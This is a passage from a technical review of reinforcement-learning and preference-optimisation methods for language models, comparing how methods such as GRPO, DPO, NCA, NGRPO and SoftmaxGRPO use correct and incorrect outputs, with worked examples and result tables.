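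An ordinary KL penalty resists every departure from the reference, including the shift of probability from wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues instead propose conditional KL regularisation, which penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct outputs. For each correct sample, it takes the log-ratio to the reference and subtracts the average log-ratio of all correct samples in the group. If two correct solutions have log-ratios of +3 and +1, an ordinary penalty acts against both increases, while the conditional penalty lowers the first and raises the second by equal amounts, keeping their average at +2. The conditional penalty doesn't apply to incorrect outputs and has no effect when a group contains fewer than two correct ones.

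They tested it by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO for up to 20 epochs. A conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved entropy among correct outputs about as well as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. The model with no penalty was the most accurate on problems similar to its training data, but its pass@k collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set. The conditional penalty generalised better than the ordinary one across the three test sets. The separation is imperfect because an update to an incorrect output still affects correct ones through the shared parameters.

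## What incorrect outputs contribute to training

Lowering the probability of incorrect outputs can shift probability to a bad answer or make the preferred one less likely, so most of the remedies above limit how much training lowers it. Yet a model can also improve by training only on its own incorrect outputs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits training on verifiable rewards into two parts. One uses only correct answers and raises their probability, while the other, called negative sample reinforcement, uses only incorrect answers and lowers theirs.

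### Training on mistakes alone

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight sampled answers per problem and a reward of +1 or −1. For testing, they sampled 256 answers to each problem. If c of n answers are correct, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one correct answer is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The table shows averages over all problems, in per cent.

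| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
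| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training with penalties alone matched or beat the untrained model at every k on all three tests, and it came within two points of the best method at k = 1. Training on correct answers alone gave similar results at k = 1 but scored below the untrained model at k = 256. Consistent with these results, entropy on the test problems fell quickly with correct answers alone, fell gradually with PPO and GRPO, and stayed close to its starting level with penalties alone.

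The results at k = 256 are the least reliable, because they measure only whether any of the 256 answers was correct. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and penalties beat GRPO there by one problem. The MATH results at moderate k are better evidence. At k = 16, training with penalties alone reached 92.4%, compared with 90.6% for GRPO and 86.2% for training with correct answers alone.

A second model, Qwen3-4B, has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this mode off, to see whether training would bring out an ability the model already had. Training only with penalties for incorrect answers raised its MATH score to 94.0% at k = 1 and 98.0% at k = 64, about the same as GRPO (93.9% and 98.2%) and the untrained model with its reasoning mode on (94.5% and 97.8%). Training only on correct answers did not improve its score.

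### Where the freed probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the gradient on the logits. In their analysis, when an incorrect answer contains a token with probability p, the penalty lowers that token's logit in proportion to p(1 − p). It raises the logit of each alternative k in proportion to p · p_k, where p_k is the probability the model already assigned to k, so the more probable alternatives rise more. Tokens with a probability near 1, such as those in ordinary grammar, hardly change because 1 − p is close to zero. The penalties on a mistake end once the model no longer makes it.

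The first factor p describes only the average over many samples. An improbable token that appears in an incorrect answer still gets almost the full push.

This is the same softmax calculation that produces the squeezing effect. It helps here because a model's own mistakes are mostly high-probability answers, like A in the four-answer example, rather than low-probability ones like D. If the model's most probable answer is correct, squeezing itself helps, because penalizing the less probable mistakes moves probability to that answer.

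However, the gradient argument doesn't explain why penalties and rewards gave such different results. In Zhu and colleagues' definitions, one objective raises the total probability of correct answers and the other lowers the total probability of incorrect ones. These totals add up to one, so the two objectives have the same gradient. With unlimited fresh samples, the two runs would be identical. The difference must come from the limited number of samples and from practical details, such as clipping, averaging over an answer's tokens and making several updates per batch.

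Sampling noise alone could account for much of it. The table shows the total weight each method puts on a group of eight answers.

| Correct answers in the group | Correct only, upward | Incorrect only, downward | GRPO, upward and downward each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

If the model already solves a problem every time, training on correct answers still raises the probability of all eight samples, which adds the same noise as the purely positive weights in the LPO experiment. Penalties have no effect on such a problem because there are no incorrect answers to penalize, but they do add noise when the model never solves a problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 63% of its answers right before training, so it probably had more problems it always solved than problems it never solved. By this reasoning, penalties alone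 should do worse with weaker models or harder problems.

### The same experiment on three kinds of base model

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (December 2025) repeated the split on a different training set, DAPO-Math, for 300 steps. It compared the results with DAPO, which uses both correct and incorrect answers.

| Base model | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only | Both |
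|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialised in mathematics | Reward rises | Reward rises, pass@32 similar to DAPO | Best |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, general pre-trained | Reward drops sharply, then recovers, but the model guesses answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuates, and the model starts to write garbled text | Reward rises |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on another model's reasoning | Performance declines | Performance declines | Reward rises |

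The results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues on the model both studies used, and on how penalties affect entropy. Penalties also led to longer answers, and rewards to shorter ones. On the distilled model, penalties gave lower training reward than using correct answers alone but better accuracy on validation problems, which supports the view that penalties preserve generalisation.

But only one of the three models improved on penalties alone without trouble. Its developers had specialised it in mathematics, so its next most likely outputs were probably sensible. When the alternatives to a mistake are poor, redistributing probability among them can lead the model to produce nonsense, as happened with Qwen3-8B-Base. Penalties were also riskier in the polarity study because it made 16 updates per batch, while Zhu and colleagues made four, so more of the penalised answers came from an outdated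 version of the policy.

The polarity study also measured "discovery", the share of short word sequences in an answer that had not appeared earlier in training. Discovery was highest when training used only penalties for incorrect answers and lowest when it used only correct answers. High discovery is weak evidence of new reasoning, because garbled text also contains new word sequences.

### How much weight to give mistakes

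Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy declines noticeably when a model is trained for hundreds of steps only by penalizing incorrect answers. They saw no such decline when they also trained on correct answers at a tenth of the weight (last row of the first table).

The best weight is uncertain. The polarity study multiplied the advantages of either correct or incorrect answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The results depended mainly on the ratio between the two, and validation accuracy was highest when correct answers had half the weight of incorrect ones. The one-tenth version also beat DAPO in that study on all three base models, by an average of 0.8 to 1.2 points over five benchmarks.

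Giving mistakes more weight also causes a technical problem. Training systems usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In the polarity study, incorrect answers widened this mismatch, and giving them more weight widened it further. The study's method, A3PO, therefore emphasises mistakes only temporarily. It doubles the advantage of the most probable fifth of tokens in incorrect answers and the least probable fifth in correct ones, then gradually reduces the extra weight to zero over 200 steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 53.2% with the decreasing weights and 51.8% with constant weights.

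Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, start from the equality in GRPO's column above. The upward and downward weights always balance, so if every answer has its own free logit, an unsampled answer gets no direct update. Dividing the positive advantages by ten breaks the balance, and every unsampled answer then rises in proportion to its current probability.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with MATH. It also included GRPO with an entropy bonus, tuned to reach almost the same entropy (0.758, compared with 0.742), to check whether higher entropy was enough to explain the gain.

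| pass@k on MATH | GRPO | Positive advantages divided by 10 | GRPO with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 76.5% | 77.2% | 75.8% |
| k = 16 | 90.3% | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| k = 256 | 92.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |

The entropy bonus made results worse and often led to repetitive output. A plausible explanation from Zhu and colleagues is that an entropy bonus raises the probability of tokens just because they are improbable, even if they are absurd, while a penalty on a mistake favours plausible alternatives. The last row is less reliable than the others, since Yu and colleagues report 95.0% for GRPO at k = 256 in their main results.

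The gain came with a risk of collapse. Yu and colleagues ran the reduced-positive configuration more than once with identical settings. One run stayed fairly stable, but another collapsed after about step 78, and the number of problems without a single correct answer swung widely and climbed to more than 110. Zhu and colleagues used the same one-tenth weighting on the same model and training set without reporting a collapse, although they didn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. It is hard to estimate from one collapse how often the configuration fails.

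Yu and colleagues suggest that the imbalance can raise the logit of a mistake the model is very confident in. In a group with one correct answer out of eight, the reduced weights add up to −2.38. A wrong answer with probability π that appears n times then changes its logit by

−0.38n + 2.38π

in units of the step size. If π is 0.5 and the answer appears only once, its logit rises by 0.81. But an answer that likely should appear about four times, and its logit then falls by 0.32. The mechanism therefore needs an unlucky sample, which could explain why only some runs fail but makes a sustained collapse harder to account for.

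One solution is to multiply positive advantages by the batch's average reward, so correct answers count for more as the model improves. This change alone raised GRPO's pass@1 on MATH from 76.5% to 77.6% and its pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 46.7% to 60.0%, a gain of four problems.

### When nearly every attempt fails

That schedule gives successes the least weight when they are rarest. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, recommend the opposite for difficult tasks with many steps, such as text-based household chores in ALFWorld. They argue that when most attempts in a group fail, the probability taken from failed outputs spreads over the vocabulary and entropy rises. They multiply the advantages of successful attempts by three, give the best attempts in a group a fixed weight of three, and leave failures unchanged.

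Each recommendation may be right in its own setting. On MATH, the model already solved most problems before this training, so the average reward was never close to zero. On a task where almost every output is wrong, multiplying by the average reward would leave the few correct outputs with almost no effect on training.

Shi and colleagues attribute the problem to failures outweighing successes in GRPO's update. The weights don't directly support this. When one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the seven failures has −0.38, so success and failure have equal total weight. But the gradients being weighted can differ greatly in size from text to text. In their method, half of the attempts are retries, in which the model reviews a failed attempt, uses a hint to restart from where it went wrong, and then trains on the corrected text without the hint. That text can be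 improbable for the model without the hint, so equal total weights don't guarantee equal effects.

On ALFWorld, GRPO's training reward levelled off at about 0.4 and its divergence from the reference model exceeded 10 after step 200, while Shi and colleagues' full method reached about 0.9. An ablation on Qwen2.5-1.5B shows how much the extra weight on successes contributed:

| Method | ALFWorld | GSM8K |
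|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.474 |
| R3L without extra weight on successes | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| R3L | 0.928 | 0.721 |

The extra weight helped, but most of the improvement over GRPO came from other parts of the method. Finding more successes helped more than reweighting the ones already in the group. The rule also needs a safeguard. If every attempt in a group fails equally, all share the highest reward, so the rule as written would give each one a positive weight of three.

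### The negative half of DPO and of reinforcement learning

Experiments that train only on mistakes can't show what negative updates do alongside positive ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the two within ordinary training runs. They collected the finished model's answers to held-out prompts. At earlier checkpoints, they computed the gradient for making those answers more likely and took its inner product with the gradients for the positive and negative parts of the training loss. A positive inner product means that part of the loss was moving the model towards its final answers.

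Pythia-2.8B was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. On prompts similar to the training data, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers and the negative half had no clear effect. On helpfulness prompts from another dataset, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers early in training and the negative half moved it away. Later, their effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change.

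An update can be useful even if it moves the model away from the final answers. Removing the negative half of the update early in training, or the positive half late in training, lowered the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that each half restrains the other, and that the late negative updates may help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

A less favourable reading of the late phase is that the negative half moves the model towards its final answers whether or not they are good. Those answers consist of the model's most likely token at each step, and squeezing raises the probability of such tokens once the rejected outputs have become improbable. But squeezing alone doesn't explain why familiar prompts showed no such effect.

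The pattern was more consistent in reinforcement learning. With PPO on the same two models, and with GRPO on Gemma 4 for tool use, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers and the negative half largely cancelled this movement. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative half as preserving alternatives, but acknowledge that they can't tell from their measure whether those alternatives are better. The cancellation is also puzzling because, with 0/1 rewards and fresh samples, both halves should on average push in the same direction, for the reason given earlier. Clipping, token averaging or slightly outdated samples may be responsible.

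They then adjusted the balance between the two halves during training. Their version of DPO starts with only the positive half and gradually shifts to only the negative half. For PPO and GRPO, they weakened or strengthened the negative half by a fixed amount or on a schedule. Averaged over three runs, these versions scored higher than the standard ones on every model and task tested. They also had more settings to tune, which gave them some advantage.

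### Learning from rejected examples with an anchor

Negative-only training can have a finite end point if the loss includes a suitable anchor. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derive such an anchor from the same statistical framework as Dayan and Hinton's early work. Their target is the reference model's distribution weighted by s(y), the probability that output y is acceptable. Fitting a model π to this target means maximising the average of s(y) · log π(y) over reference samples.

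If only rejections are available, one can write s(y) as 1 minus the probability of rejection. The 1 produces an average of log π(y) over all reference samples, which equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. The rest is a penalty on rejected outputs. With β as an adjustable weight, the objective to maximise becomes

−E_rejected[log π(y)] − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

KL(π_ref ‖ π) grows without limit as the probability π assigns to any output of the reference model approaches zero, so it can offset the unlimited gain from suppressing that output. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), cannot do this because it stays finite.

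In the four-answer example, suppose A and D are rejected because their reward is below average. They make up 65% of the reference samples. The optimum multiplies the reference probability of B and C by β and that of A and D by β − 1/0.65, then rescales.

| β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.54 | no optimum | | | |
| 1.54 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

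Here β only controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. If β is below a threshold, the coefficient on A and D is negative and the loss has no lower bound; if β is above it, rejected answers keep some probability. The threshold depends on how many samples are rejected, so a single β can be too small for one prompt and too large for another.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues observed this sensitivity on simulated control tasks, where they rejected the two worst of four sampled actions. Learning from these rejections alone required a β above 1 and collapsed quickly without the KL term, while learning from accepted actions worked at every β tested, including zero. The results were similar when they trained the language model Gemma 2B with a learned reward model. Gemma learned fastest from accepted and rejected answers together, but this also led to the earliest exploitation of errors in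 the reward model, after which its win rate as judged by GPT-4 fell.

Training against rejected examples helped most in a robot stacking task. The dataset had 140,000 recorded episodes, and a value function labelled the steps of the first 40,000 as good or bad. Imitating all the episodes earned an average reward of 24, and imitating only the steps labelled good earned 27. Imitating all the episodes while lowering the probability of the bad steps earned 77, and also using the good labels raised this to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make the effect strong, with few good examples among the labelled episodes and useful behaviour in the unlabelled ones.

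For language models, the KL term is calculated exactly, over the whole vocabulary at each token. Estimating it from samples would require enough outputs from the reference model to cover everything the policy should retain.

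## How much of the reward each method uses

Training only on correct answers, or only on incorrect ones, wastes the rest. Methods that use both can still lose much of the feedback because they keep only part of each reward or because whole groups of samples have no effect on the model.

A DPO pair records which of two outputs has the higher reward, but not by how much. In the four-answer example, "B over D" (a gap of 1) and "B over C" (a gap of 0.5) have the same loss at the start of training. The pair "B over D" also leaves out A, the most likely wrong answer. More information is lost when developers use UltraFeedback for DPO. The dataset has four outputs per prompt, each scored by GPT-4, and developers usually keep only the best output and one of the others, which discards two outputs and all four scores.

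### Explicit rewards in a contrastive loss

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, designed two losses that accept rewards for any number of outputs. The first, InfoNCA, starts from a guessing problem. Suppose that one of K outputs comes from the target distribution and the others come from the reference model. The probability that output i is the one from the target depends only on the rewards:

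t_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α)

Here α is the temperature for the rewards. The policy's implicit rewards, r̂ = β log(π/π_ref), give a second estimate of the same probability:

s_i = exp(r̂_i) / Σ exp(r̂_j)

InfoNCA training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ t_i · log s_i. This is the forward-KL loss of LPO, applied to stored outputs and a frozen reference model. The loss is lowest when every gap between implicit rewards equals the true reward gap divided by α. That holds wherever the outputs came from, so InfoNCA, unlike weighted fine-tuning, doesn't need to correct for the sampler. Because r̂ already contains β, the fitted target has a temperature of α · β.

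With two outputs, t is a soft label for the pair. The table shows how B's label loses information about the size of the reward gap as α falls.

| α | B against D (gap 1) | B against C (gap 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the loss becomes −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l), which is the DPO loss. So DPO is InfoNCA with two outputs and a temperature of zero.

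With all four answers in one group, α = 0.5 and β = 1, the first step has coefficients of −0.17 on A, +0.36 on B, −0.03 on C and −0.17 on D, so the loss now pushes A's probability down as well.

InfoNCA fits a target distribution, but like LPO it fixes only the ratios between the sampled outputs' probabilities, so it can still lower the probability of every output in the data. In the example, the ratios determine the four probabilities because they must add up to one. When a dataset stores four outputs out of countless possible ones, their total probability can fall while the ratios stay the same. Chen and colleagues observed that the preferred outputs became less likely under InfoNCA, as they did under DPO.

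### How NCA fixes the level

Their second loss, NCA, considers one output at a time and asks whether it came from the target or from the reference model:

L = −Σ [t_i · log σ(r̂_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−r̂_i)]

The first term raises the output's probability and the second lowers it. They balance at r̂_i = log(K · t_i), so the level at which each output stops depends on its reward. The table shows these levels as probabilities, again with α = 0.5 and β = 1.

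| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| NCA's level | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Target | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

NCA's levels are about 9% too low because the group contains each answer once, while the reference model would produce A far more often. The average of exp(r/α) over this group is 3.03, but the true Z is 2.77. So NCA, unlike InfoNCA, depends on the source of the outputs it trains on.

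For a single preference pair without scores, α again approaches zero. NCA then raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with coefficients that both start at 0.25β. If both implicit rewards fall to −1, the first coefficient grows to 0.60β and the second shrinks to 0.13β, whereas DPO's two coefficients are always equal. The first coefficient reaches zero at r̂_w = log 2, where the preferred output has twice its reference probability if β = 1. The second shrinks as the rejected output becomes less likely but never reaches zero, because that output's label is zero.

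### Did the extra reward information help?

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged the answers on the first two benchmarks. For the last column, people compared the answers with the DPO model's.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best output and one other | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best output paired with each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
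| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA, two outputs | 7.38 | 90.7% | |
| InfoNCA, four outputs | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA, four outputs | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA with two outputs uses the size of the reward gap, which DPO does not, but it did hardly better than DPO. Most of InfoNCA's gain came from adding two more outputs. People also liked the DPO version with three pairs per prompt, which uses the scores only to choose the best output, about as much as InfoNCA and NCA. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for using more outputs than for using the exact rewards.

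A second experiment trained models with DPO and NCA on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, so the methods had the same feedback and differed only in the loss. On eight benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5% before preference training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. A larger mixture-of-experts model fell from 56.3% to 50.1% with DPO and rose to 57.9% with NCA. On the smaller model, two sets of simple word problems account for almost three quarters of NCA's lead, and DPO did better on HumanEval. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and programming, where good outputs are rare and the preferred one is often simply correct, and consider DPO a reasonable choice for general instructions.

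### Whether clipping hides small reward differences

Du and colleagues argue that clipped methods such as PPO, which limit how far a token's probability can move, also lose information about reward size. In their example of two answers with rewards of 100 and 99, they say clipped methods give each answer a probability of about 50%, while VAR's target at β = 1 gives them 73% and 27%.

The derivation doesn't support the claim about clipping. It uses a simplified loss that multiplies each log-probability by the raw reward, and it treats the clipped ratio as roughly 1. With rewards of 100 and 99, the best split then gives the better output a probability of r₁/(r₁ + r₂) = 100/199, or 50.3%. Removing the clip gives the same split. With rewards of 1 and 0, the clipped loss would put all the probability on the better output.

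The near-even split comes from using raw rewards as weights, which the criticised methods don't do. PPO and A-LoL, an offline method that Du and colleagues also discuss, subtract a baseline first. With a baseline of 99.5, rewards of 100 and 99 become +0.5 and −0.5. GRPO also subtracts the baseline but then divides by the standard deviation, and this standardisation removes the size of the gap: the results are +1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0.

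### Groups in which every output fails

A group gives GRPO nothing to compare when all its rewards are equal. With a pass rate p and G independent samples, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Pass rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

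At a pass rate of 5%, 44% of groups of 16 contain no success. Target matching within the group doesn't fix this. *Target Policy Optimization* assigns a standardised score of 0 to every output in such a group, so the target equals the policy that generated the samples. The first update is therefore zero, and later updates on the same batch can only move the outputs' relative probabilities back toward their original values.

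In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with groups of eight answers. Only 46% of the groups contained both correct and incorrect answers on mathematics, and only 37% did on logic puzzles. The other groups gave no reward signal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a safety experiment in which GRPO had no effect with 30 prompts and began to work only with 1,000. The paper attributes this to groups with identical rewards, such as eight safe refusals, but does not count them. Eight unsafe answers would also have given no reward signal.

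DAPO's dynamic sampling discards any group that isn't mixed and draws a new one. The optimiser then trains only on mixed groups, but generating the discarded ones still takes compute. In Ellison and colleagues' mathematics runs, dynamic sampling barely changed the share of mixed groups among all those generated, which was 47%, and accuracy rose from 37.7% to 38.5%. Their own method chooses prompts in advance. It trains briefly on 512 prompts, then favours prompts whose pass rate has risen above zero but is not close to 100%. This raised the share of mixed groups to 61% and accuracy to 39.5%. The preparation used 14.7% as many samples as the main run.

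*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct sample and the model's relative performance across checkpoints. A weaker model would fail more problems anyway, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much the missing updates reduced performance.

### NGRPO's imaginary success

To learn from groups where every output fails, *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds one imaginary output with the maximum reward when it calculates the mean and standard deviation. The model never trains on this output. In a group of G failures, the mean becomes 1/(G + 1), the standard deviation becomes √G/(G + 1), and every failure gets an advantage of −1/√G, which is −0.35 for eight samples and −0.25 for sixteen.

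Giving every sample the same weight in the update provides little information about which outputs would be correct. The average of ∇ log π over all fresh samples is zero, so lowering the probability of an incorrect output moves the model, on average, p/(1 − p) times as far towards correct outputs as raising the probability of a correct one. At a pass rate of 5%, this factor is 1/19. A group of sixteen failures therefore provides about a twentieth of the average signal that GRPO gets from a group with one success, while the random part of the update does not shrink in the same way.

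The imaginary output also shifts the balance in mixed groups towards lowering probabilities. To keep training stable, Nan and colleagues stop lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by 16%, but let it rise by up to 24% in correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, adding the components one by one. The scores are areas under the pass@k curve for k from 1 to 256.

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
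|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.3 | 81.0 |
| With the imaginary output, mixed groups only | 29.6 | 83.9 |
| With separate clipping limits as well | 30.5 | 84.4 |
| With all-fail groups as well | 31.3 | 86.1 |

The failed groups account for a quarter of the gain on AIME and a third on AMC23. The rest comes from how NGRPO treats groups that GRPO could already use. The experiments on negative reinforcement had already shown a benefit from penalising mistakes more strongly than rewarding successes. NGRPO is also sensitive to the number of imaginary outputs. With four instead of one, the AIME score dropped to 28.9, close to that of plain GRPO.

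Other methods use information other than the rewards. When all rewards are equal, *EP-GRPO* (2026) calculates advantages from the model's entropy at each token. *EmoGavel* (2026), a method for judgements about emotion, adds the known correct output to a failed group, then raises its probability and lowers those of the other outputs. This supplies the missing direction, but only when developers already have a correct output.

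### Weighting prompts by difficulty

Mixed groups also differ in how much they change the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with 0/1 rewards, GRPO's update for a prompt is the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect outputs. The standard deviation is the same whether one or seven of eight outputs are correct, so GRPO gives a hard prompt and a nearly solved one the same weight.

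Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, replace the standardised advantage with

A_i = G · w_i − 1, where w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ exp(r_j/τ)

and τ is the temperature. Up to the factor G, these are the first-step coefficients of LPO's forward KL, with the target calculated from raw rewards. At a low temperature and with 0/1 rewards, they become MaxRL's advantages. The table shows the total upward and downward weight in a group of eight.

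| Correct answers | GRPO, up and down | NGRPO, up and down | SoftmaxGRPO at τ = 0.1, up and down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2.83 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 and 2.65 | 1.87 and 3.74 | 7.00 and 7.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 and 4.00 | 3.58 and 4.47 | 4.00 and 4.00 |
| 7 | 2.65 and 2.65 | 2.47 and 2.83 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| 8 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

SoftmaxGRPO gives a prompt with one success seven times the weight of a prompt with seven successes, but it still gives no weight to groups in which all rewards are equal.

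Hernandez and colleagues measured how much of the total gradient went to prompts of different difficulty. On GSM8K, prompts with a pass rate of at least 90% received 36.4% of the gradient under GRPO and 10.0% under SoftmaxGRPO. The other GSM8K figures fit the theory less well. SoftmaxGRPO should favour prompts with pass rates between 50% and 70% over those between 70% and 90%, but the share of the harder group fell from 40% to 12% while that of the easier group more than doubled. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the shift followed the expected order, though the share of nearly solved prompts fell less, from 9.6% to 5.1%.

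These are the accuracies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with an exact check and with a weaker reward that measures similarity to a reference answer:

| Task | GRPO, exact | SoftmaxGRPO, exact | GRPO, similarity | SoftmaxGRPO, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Countdown | 57.7% | 58.1% | 45.1% | 48.4% |
| DeepMath | 50.9% | 51.8% | 38.5% | 39.7% |

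The gains are larger with the similarity reward, which takes many values, perhaps because a fixed temperature keeps small differences in reward small. But a fixed temperature has to suit the scale of the rewards. On GSM8K with groups of eight, accuracy stayed between 75.0% and 75.8% for temperatures up to 0.5 and dropped to 61.1% at 1.

### Failures under an exponential target

When rewards are 0 or 1 and β is small, fitting an exponential target, as BOLT does, is nearly the same as training on correct outputs alone. An incorrect output gets e^(−1/β) times the weight of a correct one for the same prompt. This factor is 0.14 at β = 0.5 and 0.00005 at β = 0.1.

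BOLT uses the number of failures because it divides each output's weight by the average weight. A correct output therefore counts about sixteen times as much when it is the only success among sixteen as when all sixteen are correct. The text of the failed outputs has practically no effect unless every output fails.

Huang and colleagues used both directions of the KL divergence in GIST to work out which stored outputs and tokens are most informative. At the start of training, all correct outputs for a prompt fall short of their target probabilities by the same factor. Among incorrect outputs, those the model generates most often contribute most to the mismatch.

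The target distribution multiplies each token's reference probability by the factor by which choosing it changes the average of exp(r/β) over all possible continuations. A token with reference probability q can become at most 1/q times as probable, so a token at 0.90 can rise by only 11%, while one at 0.10 can become ten times as probable. Large gains in a correct solution can therefore come only from unlikely tokens, whereas the likely tokens matter most in an incorrect solution because they are confident errors.

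GIST turns this into a selection procedure:

1. Sample 16 outputs per prompt in the ordinary way and 16 at a low sampling temperature, which favours the model's most likely tokens.
2. Keep four correct outputs from the ordinary samples and four incorrect ones from the low-temperature samples.
3. Drop every prompt that can't supply both.
4. Train on the tokens of below-average probability in correct outputs and on those of above-average probability in incorrect outputs.

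Huang and colleagues tested the token rule with BOLT, using Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K and changing only which tokens of the correct outputs they used. Unlike flexible accuracy, strict accuracy requires the prescribed answer format.

| Tokens from correct outputs | Share of tokens | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Random | 31% | 44.8% | 45.6% |
| Most probable | 31% | 44.1% | 47.2% |
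| Below-average probability | 31% | 45.8% | 49.7% |

The unlikely tokens did best on both measures, as the theory predicts. Each row is a single run with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Across three models, GIST raised BOLT's average over three benchmarks by 1.3 to 2.6 points. On GSM8K, it used 67% fewer tokens than training on all outputs for the same prompts. But the selection kept only 1,593 of 6,973 GSM8K prompts, excluding the hardest and easiest problems entirely.

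The experiments provide little evidence about the value of incorrect outputs. GIST selects informative failures, but BOLT then gives them a weight of only 0.00005. Huang and colleagues also combined GIST with plain supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the selected failures at full weight. On every model and benchmark, this still beat imitating all the outputs, possibly in part because the selected tokens in failures had an average probability of 0.97, so imitating them hardly changes the model. The analysis implies that training should directly lower the probability of confident errors, but neither version does this.

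### The price of fuller use

A method that uses the size of the rewards is also affected by errors in them. Suppose a reward model overrates the worthless answer D, whose true reward is 0. The table shows D's target probability and the label for a pair of B and D.

| Reward given to D | Target, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0.1 | Pair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 | B over D |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001 | B over D |
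| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.07 | B over D |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.60 | D over B |

At β = 0.1, the target changes little when errors in the reward leave B clearly ahead, but once D overtakes B, D gets most of the probability even though it is a bad answer. The pair label changes only when an error reverses the order of the two answers, and it is then equally wrong whether the error is large or small.

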